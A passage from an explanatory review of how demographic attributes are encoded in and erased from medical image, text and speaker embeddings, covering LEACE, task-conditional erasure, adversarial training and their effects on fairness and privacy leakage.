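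Patients with many findings, rare findings or unusual embeddings tended to be more exposed, though most of the variation in exposure remained unexplained. Patients with more images also seemed more exposed, mainly because the study scored each patient by their most exposed image, so having more images gave them more chances of a high score.

The only hint that encoding demographics might cause harm comes from comparing three encoders. RAD-DINO encoded demographics most strongly and exposed patients most, followed by DINOv2 and then BiomedCLIP. Two unrelated rankings of three encoders would match by chance one time in six. Richer embeddings might also reveal more about age or sex and make individual patients easier to memorise, without either effect causing the other.

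### The effect of erasing sex, race and age

Askari and Golnari also tested the causal claim by erasing sex, race and age together from the CheXpert embeddings. They used LEACE, a method that removes the information a linear classifier could use to predict chosen attributes. They then trained new heads and repeated the measurements. The results below are for the large MLP heads trained for 30 epochs. The underdiagnosis gaps for age compare each group with patients aged 60 to 80.

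| Measure | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference AUROC | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, Black and White patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Age AUROC, MLP probe | 0.820 | 0.561 | 0.853 | 0.692 |
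| Sex AUROC, MLP probe | 0.914 | 0.794 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

Erasure did not reduce membership inference, but it substantially reduced underdiagnosis gaps by age. Before erasure, the heads on BiomedCLIP embeddings wrongly classified about 17 more of every 100 ill patients as healthy among under-40s than among those aged 60 to 80. After erasure, the difference was about five. This is the most direct evidence that heads on frozen embeddings use age-related information in a way that affects which ill patients they miss. The apparent narrowing of the racial gap with BiomedCLIP is much less certain because its confidence interval included zero.

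A shift in scores could explain the age result. Younger patients are more often healthy, so a head that can estimate age will tend to give them higher scores for "no finding", and erasing age removes that shift. Errors for the oldest patients changed in the opposite direction, as expected under this explanation. Before erasure, the BiomedCLIP heads classified ill patients aged 80 or over as healthy less often than those aged 60 to 80, but after erasure they did so more often.

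The effect was also larger when erasure removed more of the age information. After erasure, an MLP probe could barely predict age from BiomedCLIP embeddings but still reached 0.692 with RAD-DINO. The diagnostic heads were also MLPs, so they could have kept using the remaining age information. However, two encoders are not enough to establish this pattern.

These results call for caution because the confidence intervals for the changes in the gaps come from only three random splits. The study also erased sex, race and age together, and erasing age removes any signs of disease that vary linearly with age, so the improvement may not come from removing age itself. A smaller gap could mean that fewer young patients were missed or that more older ones were. Overall diagnostic AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

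The fairness results also differed on the NIH data, where the heads called ill patients aged 60 to 80 healthy 6 to 10 percentage points less often than ill patients aged 40 to 60. Askari and Golnari did not repeat the erasure on this data. All their heads used frozen encoders, so a hospital that retrains a whole encoder could get different results.

The title *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* is broader than the study's evidence on privacy. The experiment tested only membership inference, meaning whether someone's images could be identified as training data for a diagnostic head. It did not test whether an outsider could link a patient's records, which is another privacy risk. When the risk is attribute inference, encoding the attribute is itself the exposure, and an MLP could still predict sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO embeddings after erasure.

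### Why a model blind to demographics can be unfair

Even if using age can widen a gap, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argued in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that removing every trace of it is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. If embeddings have exactly the same distribution in two groups, no probe can tell the groups apart, and a head that sees only the embeddings must flag the same share of people in each group. If one group has more disease, the head must therefore make mistakes.

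For example, let 25% of older patients and 5% of younger patients have a disease. A perfect test would flag 25% and 5%. If the head has to flag 15% of each, it misses at least 10% of all older patients and falsely flags at least 10% of all younger ones. In general, if π₀ and π₁ are the shares of each group with the disease and e₀ and e₁ are the groups' error rates, then

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

Changing the share flagged shifts errors between the groups, but their error rates still add up to at least 20 percentage points. Breast cancer is an extreme case, where flagging men and women equally often would be absurd.

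A less strict approach makes the embeddings match only among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows groups to have different rates of disease and gives them equal error rates. But if ill men usually have more severe disease than ill women, the encoder must give some mild cases in women the same embeddings as severe cases in men. The head then can't distinguish them, and the same risk score means different things for the two sexes.

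In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.89 and an error-rate gap of 0.28. Making the groups' representations match overall lowered the AUROC to 0.79 and widened the gap to 0.40. Matching them only among people with the same outcome gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a gap of 0.08. On a dataset about crime in American communities, however, both approaches widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.28.

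Liver transplantation shows how ignoring sex can harm women. American hospitals rank waiting patients partly by a score called MELD, which for many years did not include sex. The score uses creatinine, a waste product that rises in the blood as the kidneys fail. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* explains that women received fewer points for creatinine because they tend to have less muscle and therefore lower creatinine levels. The version used until 2023 could underestimate women's risk of death by up to 2.4 points. Its replacement, MELD 3.0, adds 1.33 points for women.

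Including sex did not solve the problem either. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) compared patients listed just before and just after the change. Survival to 180 days was 92.9% for women and 93.9% for men under the old score, and 92.3% and 92.8% under the new one. The gap was smaller under the new score, but not significantly so, and survival fell for both sexes. The researchers suggest that women still face other disadvantages, such as being too small for many donated livers. The example is also a limited test of Petersen and colleagues' argument, because the old score left out sex but still varied with it through creatinine. Embeddings with no information about sex would not have that link.

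The main argument against Petersen and colleagues comes from testing models at new hospitals. In the 2024 study, Yang and colleagues selected from their Boston-trained networks by several criteria and tested the selected networks on X-rays from elsewhere. The networks that encoded the least about an attribute had smaller gaps between groups, on average, than those that had been fairest in Boston. A link between age and disease may reflect who attended one hospital, and a model that relies on it can make errors where the link is different. Yang and colleagues accept that removing all reliance on sex would be wrong for a disease such as breast cancer, where sex directly affects the risk. Petersen and colleagues accept that discouraging unnecessary encoding may help if it stops short of full removal. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier methods may have helped because they failed to remove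 all the information.

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They prove that if a model is used on the same kind of patients it was trained on, removing sensitive information cannot both change what the model encodes and preserve everything useful for diagnosis. Removing an attribute that helps to predict the label loses useful information, and ordinary training would not have encoded an attribute that doesn't help. The second point rests on an assumption that self-supervised encoders do not meet, because they learn without diagnostic labels and so are not trained to discard sex when a later task does not need it. A hospital may therefore be able to remove sex from frozen embeddings with little loss of performance, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, but this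 will not make the head's errors fairer if the head was not using sex.

Removing group information can help when the training data contains a misleading link that is absent when the model is used. Jones and colleagues created such links in five medical image collections and trained 660 models. Removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when the disease looked different in that group's training images and the groups were easy to tell apart. It offered little benefit when the misleading link came from unequal disease rates or inconsistent labels, and it lowered accuracy for both groups when the groups were hard to tell apart. A hospital would therefore need to know why its data is biased before deciding whether to remove an attribute, but the researchers note that the cause is rarely fully known.

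## Erasing an attribute from existing embeddings

A hospital that has already computed its embeddings can try to remove an attribute such as sex or age before sharing them. Concept erasure does this by applying a fixed formula to each embedding, without retraining the encoder. The best-understood formula, LEACE, provably stops linear classifiers from predicting the attribute, at least on the data used to fit the formula. In Askari and Golnari's experiment, LEACE narrowed the age gaps in underdiagnosis but did not reduce membership inference. When the attribute is associated with the diagnosis that the embeddings are meant to support, LEACE can make diagnosis worse and still leave the attribute readable among patients with the same diagnosis.

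### From repeated projections to LEACE

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method called iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes from every embedding the direction the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier until no linear classifier does better than guessing. On word embeddings, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The researchers also warned that gender could be undetectable across a whole dataset but still predictable within a subgroup, such as nurses. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, a 2022 study, later found that a single well-chosen projection protected about as well as the 35 rounds.

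*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. An embedding is linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. The paper proves that this is true exactly when the average embedding is the same in every group.

If men and women have the same average embedding, a linear classifier can't predict sex with a lower average loss than a constant guess. The classifier's average score for each group is the score it gives that group's average embedding, so both groups have the same average score. The usual training losses are convex, so giving everyone that score would produce an average loss no higher than the classifier's.

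Equal averages are also necessary. Take a logistic classifier whose weights are all zero, so that it gives everyone the same probability p, the share of women in the data. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is

p(1 − p)(μ_men − μ_women),

where μ is a group's average embedding. If the averages differ, the gradient is not zero, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss and the classifier beats the constant guess.

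The proof concerns losses, and a linear score can have the same average in both groups but still rank one group mostly above the other. Suppose every woman scores 0, while 90% of men score −1 and 10% score 9. Both averages are 0, but a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man 90% of the time.

### The formula in two dimensions

Many linear transformations make the group averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance:

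r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ).

Here x is one person's embedding and μ is the average over everyone. The matrix W whitens the embeddings, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. P picks out the part of a whitened embedding that lies along the line between the group averages, and W⁻¹ reverses the whitening.

Suppose each embedding has two uncorrelated numbers, with averages of 0 and standard deviations of 4 and 1. Half of the patients are women, whose average embedding is (2, 0.5), and the men's average is (−2, −0.5). LEACE changes one patient's embedding, (6, −1), as follows.

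1. Whitening divides the first number by 4. The patient moves to (1.5, −1), and the group averages move to (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5).
2. Projection removes the part along the line between the averages, which is now the diagonal. For this patient that part is (0.25, 0.25), which leaves (1.25, −1.25). Both group averages become (0, 0).
3. Reversing the whitening multiplies the first number by 4, so the patient ends at (5, −1.25).

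The patient's embedding has moved by about 1. Without whitening, a projection along the line between the original averages would have moved it to (0.59, −2.35), a distance of about 5.6. Over the whole dataset, the average squared change is 8.5 with whitening and 15.1 without.

All the erased embeddings in this example lie on a single line, so erasure has removed one of the two dimensions. In an embedding of 768 numbers, erasing a two-valued attribute removes one dimension out of 768. The earlier method, nullspace projection, removes many more. To erase 18 grammatical categories from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left the categories partly readable.

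*LEACE* also erased gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicts each person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased embeddings, however, raised the difference to 0.158. The refitted result is more relevant to a data release, because recipients train their own classifiers.

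### What linear erasure leaves behind

A nonlinear classifier can still predict an attribute when the groups have the same average embedding. Suppose that one number in an embedding is 0 for every man, 1 for half of the women and −1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would leave the number unchanged, but checking whether it is 0 identifies every man. Similarly, in the earlier chest X-ray experiment, an MLP could still predict sex almost perfectly from RAD-DINO embeddings after erasure.

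Some newer methods try to block nonlinear classifiers too. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier methods on text embeddings. In its two main comparisons, even after the best of these methods was applied, nonlinear classifiers were still 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common group. The paper's own method, Obliviator, gradually reshapes the embeddings to reduce a measure of dependence that includes nonlinear patterns. It brought the classifiers close to chance, but often made the embeddings considerably less useful.

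*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a method that loses less of the other information in the embedding. It trains one network to produce an erased embedding and a second to rebuild the original from the erased embedding plus the attribute. The erased embedding therefore has to keep everything except the attribute, and a penalty discourages it from depending on the attribute. On BERT embeddings of biographies, when accuracy at predicting gender had fallen to about 56%, roughly chance, accuracy at predicting profession was still about 74%. With Obliviator it was 56%, or 61% when Obliviator could also use the profession labels.

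The theoretical guarantee for this method assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. But profession is related to gender, and many illnesses are related to age. Simai and colleagues call the assumption idealised, though small departures from it did little damage in their simulations. *LEACE* conjectures that preventing every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute, without damaging the embeddings, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem as largely unsolved.

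LEACE's guarantee is also limited to the data used to fit it. The averages in a sample differ slightly from those in the population, so a small difference between the groups remains in new patients. He and colleagues give a rough upper estimate of what a linear attacker could achieve with that difference:

AUROC ≈ Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p)))),

where d is the number of values in the embedding, n is the number of people used to fit the eraser and p is the share with the attribute. With 768 values and 10,000 people, half of them women, the estimate is 0.65. With 100,000 people it falls to 0.55. On the fitting data itself, a fully trained linear probe scores exactly 0.5 by construction, so a hospital that tests its eraser there learns nothing about new patients.

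### The conflict between overall and within-diagnosis erasure

LEACE makes the average embedding the same for people with and without an attribute across the whole dataset, whatever task the embeddings are for. If people with the attribute are ill more often, a useful diagnostic score should be higher for them on average, but He and colleagues prove that it cannot be if LEACE meets its target.

The earlier discussion of imputation used π₁ and π₀ for the shares of people with and without the attribute who have the diagnosis, and β for π₁ − π₀. Suppose that a linear head gives healthy patients an average score of g₀ and ill patients an average of g₁, and that the attribute makes no difference to the average among patients with the same diagnosis. The average score is then g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀) for people with the attribute and g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀) for everyone else. The difference is

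β(g₁ − g₀).

Linear guardedness over the whole dataset requires this to be zero. If β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the head gives ill and healthy patients the same average score. So when the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, a release that keeps a linear signal for the diagnosis cannot be guarded both overall and within each diagnosis group.

If the head remains useful after LEACE, its scores have to depend on the attribute in some other way. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of healthy people with and without the attribute, and let ill people score d higher in both groups. The group averages are m₁ + π₁d and m₀ + π₀d. Setting them equal gives

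m₁ − m₀ = −βd.

For example, suppose 75% of people with the attribute and 25% of those without it are ill, so β = 0.5, and the class separation d is 2.

| | Average score, healthy | Average score, ill | Share ill | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure, with the attribute | 0 | 2 | 75% | 1.5 |
| Before erasure, without it | 0 | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| After erasure, with the attribute | −1 | 1 | 75% | 0.5 |
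| After erasure, without it | 0 | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

Erasure has lowered the scores of people with the attribute by 1 relative to those of people without it. An ill person with the attribute now scores only 1 point above a healthy person without it, instead of 2. If scores within each of the four groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC for that comparison falls from 0.92 to 0.76. An ill person without the attribute becomes easier to distinguish from a healthy person with it, but such pairs are much rarer. If half the people have the attribute, the overall diagnostic AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.83.

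Erasure also worsens privacy in this example. Before erasure, someone who already knew the diagnosis could learn nothing about the attribute from the score. Afterwards, people with the attribute score one standard deviation lower than others with the same diagnosis, so the score predicts the attribute within each diagnosis group with an AUROC of 0.76. This is conditional leakage, the information an embedding contains about an attribute beyond what the permitted task label already provides. Real embeddings usually have conditional leakage before erasure too, so LEACE can still reduce it overall.

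The conflict would remain even with a perfect nonlinear eraser. He and colleagues prove that if embeddings are fully independent of the attribute but still informative about an associated diagnosis, they must reveal something about the attribute once the diagnosis is known. This may partly explain why Akbari and colleagues found that erasing race from tweet embeddings hurt sentiment prediction more when they made race and sentiment more strongly associated in the sample. They attribute the extra loss to a biased estimate of dependence from the skewed sample, but the proof suggests that some of it was unavoidable.

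*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes a variant of LEACE that also preserves the linear association between the embeddings and the task label. It cannot avoid the conflict either, because it still makes the overall averages equal. In He and colleagues' tests, retrained linear classifiers performed almost identically with the two methods, differing by at most 0.009.

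### Chest tubes in a release of X-ray embeddings

He and colleagues tested all this on the 19,237 New Zealand chest X-rays described earlier, with pneumothorax as the permitted task and the chest tube as the sensitive attribute. β is about 0.77. They fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained the attackers on a second and tested on a third. Each attacker was either a logistic regression or an MLP, whichever did better on validation data. The table gives AUROCs for RAD-DINO embeddings.

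| | Original | After LEACE | After task-conditional erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker does not know the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, MLP head | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the embeddings passed two common audits. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as LEACE guarantees. An attacker who did not know the diagnosis reached 0.804 on new patients, below the imputation ceiling of 0.886, so the embeddings seemed to reveal no more than the diagnosis would. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. LEACE had reduced this AUROC from 0.870, but most of the leakage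 remained.

Erasure reduced the linear head's performance more than the MLP head's, and the linear head's losses follow the pattern in the worked example. Its AUROC for separating patients with both a pneumothorax and a tube from patients with neither fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. For pneumothorax patients without a tube, the AUROC fell much less, from 0.89 to 0.81. The MLP head lost only 0.021 AUROC overall, because it could still use much of the diagnostic information that LEACE had made inaccessible to linear heads.

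TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), He and colleagues' alternative, calculates the average difference between embeddings of images with and without a tube separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax, then removes those two directions. It does not require the overall averages for images with and without a tube to match, so it can leave the difference between these two patient groups largely intact. The hospital needs the diagnoses and tube labels to fit the eraser, but can then apply it to every embedding without them.

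TC-LEACE kept the linear head's AUROC at 0.865, recovering about three quarters of what LEACE had lost, with nearly the same leakage within diagnosis groups (0.767). An audit that ignored the diagnosis would wrongly rank LEACE above TC-LEACE, because an attacker who doesn't know the diagnosis does better after TC-LEACE (0.857) than after LEACE (0.804). Much of that advantage comes from the link between tubes and pneumothorax, which anyone who knows the diagnosis can exploit anyway.

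The remaining leakage is mostly nonlinear, and neither method is designed to remove it. Part of it also comes from applying the eraser to new patients. In a follow-up analysis, the team fitted each eraser to the same embeddings they would release. The MLP attacker's AUROC within diagnosis groups was then 0.655 with TC-LEACE and 0.740 with LEACE. A hospital releasing one fixed batch could do the same if it has labels for the whole batch.

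This is the most realistic test of erasure on medical embeddings, but it covers one attribute, one diagnosis and one hospital. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, and they determine about half of the within-diagnosis score. The team had also run exploratory analyses on these images before fixing its hypotheses. With DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, TC-LEACE again recovered about three quarters of the linear head's loss, but leakage within diagnosis groups was slightly higher than with LEACE (by 0.025 and 0.023).

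### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To find out when the choice of eraser matters, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". They tested 85 pairs of labels with four general image encoders, treating one label in each pair as the task and the other as the sensitive attribute. The size of β ranged from 0 to 0.684 and was largest for smiling and high cheekbones. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and kept 80% of the people out of their exploratory work.

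After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label still reached average AUROCs of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the encoder. On average, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original advantage over chance. Linear attackers without the label reached only 0.538 to 0.554, so an audit limited to linear probes would have missed nearly all the leakage.

One of the team's hypotheses was that TC-LEACE would reduce the linear head's losses on comparisons between people with and without the sensitive attribute, averaged over all 85 pairs. The average fell for every encoder, but the hypothesis failed because the result was no longer statistically significant after correction for 12 tests (adjusted p-values of 0.056 to 0.109). The test was also weaker than planned, because only 356 of the 1,000 random resamples met the team's minimum group sizes.

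TC-LEACE helped mainly in the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where it removed about two thirds of these losses. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes two directions instead of one. The choice of method therefore matters for a chest tube and a pneumothorax, but probably much less for sex and most chest X-ray findings. If 12% of men and 10% of women have a finding, β is 0.02, and a class separation of 2 forces a shift of only 0.04. This is consistent with earlier experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which removing sex barely affected diagnosis.

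A hospital can estimate how much performance a linear head will lose from LEACE before using it. The bell-curve calculation in the worked example, applied to each pair's original embeddings, predicted the losses on these comparisons with an average error of about 0.003. On the chest X-rays, it overestimated the loss, predicting 0.146 when the measured loss was 0.128.

### Orthogonalisation can add information

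*Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different linear method for chest X-rays. It uses regression to predict each number in the embedding from the patient's age, sex and race, then keeps only what the regression cannot explain. With embeddings from Google's encoder, the AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, while diagnostic performance fell by 1.39%. But the researchers tested only linear models, and the method is designed to prevent those from predicting the removed attributes.

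When He et al. applied the method to chest tubes, the MLP attacker became better at detecting them within diagnosis groups. Its AUROC rose from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, from 0.814 to 0.880 with DINOv2, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP.

Suppose, for example, that an embedding contains a single number, 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for everyone else. That number averages 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among those without one. Orthogonalisation subtracts the group average from each patient's number.

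| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and tube | 1 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 1 | 0.89 |
| Tube, no pneumothorax | 0 | −0.88 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.11 |

Both groups now average 0, so a linear probe for the tube fails. But the number has four possible values, and each one reveals both the diagnosis and whether the patient has a tube. Processing an embedding alone cannot add information about an attribute, but orthogonalisation can because it also takes the attribute as an input. LEACE and TC-LEACE apply the same formula to everyone, so they cannot add information this way, although they can make existing information easier to read.

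### Accuracy when disease rates differ

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves the previous section's bound on the error rates of a head that flags equal shares of two groups. If a head flags a share f of a group in which a share π is ill, it must be wrong about at least |π − f| of that group, because f would equal π if it made no errors. Since f is the same for both groups, their error rates add up to at least the difference between their disease rates, whatever f is. At least one group therefore has an error rate of half that difference or more.

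In the chest-tube data, the error rates for patients with and without a tube would have to add up to at least 77 percentage points. A head could flag pneumothorax in 11% of each group, make no mistakes about patients without a tube, and miss the condition in 77% of patients with a tube. Only about 7% of the images show a tube, so its overall accuracy would still be 94%, and a hospital that checked only overall accuracy might not notice the failure.

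The bound applies in full to a perfect eraser, but LEACE equalises only the groups' average scores from linear heads. The share of each group scoring above a threshold can still differ, and an MLP head can use any nonlinear information about the attribute that remains.

### The labels an eraser needs

To remove an attribute, a hospital has to know it for many patients. LEACE needs the attribute for everyone in the fitting data, and TC-LEACE also needs the diagnosis. Weber and colleagues' method needs the attribute for every patient whose embedding the hospital releases, including new ones. Hospitals usually have sex and age on file, but a watch company that does not know which customers take antidepressants would have to collect that information from some of them before it could fit an eraser for antidepressant use.

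Rare combinations of diagnosis and attribute are a particular problem for TC-LEACE. To fit an eraser, He and colleagues required at least 50 examples of each combination. In each round of the chest-tube experiment, TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images showing a tube but no pneumothorax. In that group, a linear attacker did better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.651 against 0.608).

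Random errors in the labels do less harm than errors that follow a pattern. If a hospital's codes miss 30% of depression cases at random, the average embeddings of the recorded groups differ less than those of the true groups, but in the same direction, and LEACE uses only the direction. If patients who rarely see a doctor are less likely to have a code, however, LEACE will partly remove signs of frequent hospital visits and may leave some signs of depression.

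## Changing the training or restricting the release

Concept erasure edits existing embeddings. A developer can instead train the encoder not to encode the attribute, and a hospital or company can add noise to its embeddings or release less information. Each approach hinders some attackers but not others. Training methods have often done much better in their developers' own tests than against a newly trained classifier.

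### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, a second network called the adversary tries to predict the attribute from the embedding, while the encoder learns to do its task and make the adversary fail. Let h be the encoder, c the task head, a the adversary, y the task label and s the attribute. The encoder and head minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − λL(a(h(x)), s),

while the adversary minimises L(a(h(x)), s). L is the prediction loss, and λ sets how much the encoder gives up on its task to hide the attribute. In self-supervised training, a loss such as InfoNCE replaces the first term. Developers usually train everything at once with a gradient reversal layer. It passes the embedding to the adversary unchanged, but flips the sign of the adversary's training signal on its way back to the encoder.

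Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that embeddings can still reveal race after the adversary used in training can no longer predict it. They trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative, using equal numbers of tweets from Black and White users, with race estimated from the users' location and wording. Without an adversary, a classifier could predict race from the network's embeddings with 64.5% accuracy. With one, the adversary's own accuracy fell to 49%, no better than chance. But a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder's embeddings reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

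The fresh classifier had the same design and training data as the adversary, so greater power does not explain its success. Memorisation does not explain it either, because fresh classifiers also beat chance on the tweets used for adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg found that the tweets whose race label was consistently predictable contained rarer words than the others. The encoder sees a rare word only a few times in training, so it has few chances to learn to hide what the word reveals. Another likely reason is that the encoder only has to beat the current adversary, which must keep adjusting as the encoder changes, whereas a fresh classifier can be trained for as long as needed on an encoder that no longer changes.

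Using five adversaries at once lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could no longer learn its main task. Larger adversaries and higher values of λ helped only in some settings.

Newer methods also hide information better from their own adversaries than from newly trained classifiers. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six adversarial methods for hiding gender in motion-sensor data while preserving the wearer's activity. The methods' own adversaries kept 0% to 18% of the original advantage over guessing, but newly trained classifiers kept 56% to 66%. On voice recordings, new classifiers kept 69% to 89% of the advantage against five of the six methods. They kept only 13% against the sixth, but that method also destroyed most of the information about which digit the speaker had said.

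Chen and colleagues propose replacing each person's record with someone else's. A network picks the substitute at random from 4,096 stored records, favouring those that match on the attributes to keep and ignoring the attribute to hide. On the motion data, a newly trained classifier could no longer predict gender better than guessing, while predictions of activity kept 98% of their advantage over guessing. The method reliably preserves only the attributes its developers specify. On the voice recordings, predictions of digits kept 97% of their advantage, but predictions of age, which the developers had not specified, kept only 28%. A hospital using the method would risk losing signs of any illness it had not listed. It would also be releasing real records, so the people in the stored set would need protection too.

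### The speaker-embedding study

In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested adversarial training on a self-supervised encoder. They used English Common Voice clips from 11,209 speakers and trained the encoder to match two distorted excerpts of the same clip. They then probed the embeddings of held-out test speakers.

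| Attribute | Linear probe | MLP probe | Largest group's share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 89.7% | 91.0% | 80.0% |
| Age, three groups | 37.9% | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Accent, five groups | 26.3% | 30.3% | 51.2% |

The embeddings clearly encode gender, though always guessing "male" would be right about 80% of the time. The results for age and accent are much harder to interpret, because both probes did worse than always guessing the largest group. The researchers weighted their training losses to compensate for unequal groups, which can lower a probe's accuracy even when it has picked up information about age or accent. They conclude that age and accent are encoded mainly in nonlinear form, because the MLP did better than the linear probe. But on the validation speakers, the MLP did slightly worse on both.

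The team then added adversaries for all three attributes. They used the equal error rate to measure how much this worsened speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two clips come from the same person. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects true matches as often as it accepts false ones.

| λ | Verification AUROC | Equal error rate | Gender, linear | Gender, MLP | Age, MLP | Accent, MLP |
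|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.830 | 23.8% | 91.2% | 93.5% | 47.0% | 40.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.775 | 29.2% | 89.7% | 91.0% | 47.5% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 0.743 | 31.1% | 85.4% | 77.7% | 46.6% | 41.2% |
| 2 | 0.734 | 32.1% | 80.9% | 76.5% | 47.5% | 41.2% |
| 5 | 0.621 | 40.1% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

The gender figures in the first two rows are identical to the validation and test results without an adversary, so they are probably a copying error. The other rows show gender becoming harder to predict as λ rises. But once accuracy falls below the 80% that guessing would achieve, it no longer measures how much information remains, so AUROC would have been a better measure. The MLP's scores for age and accent did not fall, and its accent score was higher than without an adversary.

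Some loss in verification was unavoidable, because gender helps to tell speakers apart. If 80% of speakers are men, 32% of random pairs of different speakers are a man and a woman. An embedding that encoded only gender would therefore reach a verification AUROC of 0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66. The embeddings trained with λ = 5 scored below 0.66.

The second remedy, a causal bottleneck, splits the embedding in two. One part, of 32 to 100 numbers, learns to predict gender, age and accent. The system uses only the other part, the residual, for verification. The residual is trained against adversaries and penalized for covarying with the first part, but the penalty removes only linear relationships between the two.

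Linear probes predicted gender from the residual with 58% to 70% accuracy, but speaker verification became unreliable, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.63. In five of the 11 reported settings, the AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than chance. An embedding that barely distinguishes speakers may reveal little about gender because it has lost most information about the voice. Gender accuracy was little better for the first part, which was supposed to collect the gender information, at 68% to 70%. The paper describes the encoder as trainable in one place and frozen in another, so it is unclear how far the design itself caused these results.

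The team repeated the adversarial experiment on 1,024 speakers from a collection of voice-assistant requests. Verification AUROC was lower from the start, at 0.737, and fell to 0.563 with λ at 5. The MLP predicted gender with 53.43% accuracy at every value of λ, with no variation between runs. It was probably predicting the same gender for every speaker, so this result is not evidence that the embeddings had lost gender information.

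Speaker verification also links recordings of the same person. Lower accuracy therefore hurts a bank that identifies customers by voice, but helps someone who does not want their recordings connected.

### Compressing embeddings for one task

Some developers remove unwanted information by making the embedding very small. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) describes an encoder, trained with task labels, that reduces images of handwritten digits from 784 pixels to two numbers. A simple classifier reached 98.6% accuracy on these two numbers and 92.4% on the raw pixels. This comparison makes compression look better than it is, because the neural network that produced the two numbers had already learned to recognise digits.

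Samuelson, an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, argues that nobody can reconstruct the original input from such embeddings. Even if that is right, an attacker might still infer attributes, since a single number can reveal a patient's sex without revealing the rest of the scan. Compression should best hide attributes unrelated to the task, since the diagnosis alone reveals something about any attribute associated with it. A hospital would also lose the main advantage of a foundation model, because it could not reuse the embeddings for other tasks.

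### Whom differential privacy protects

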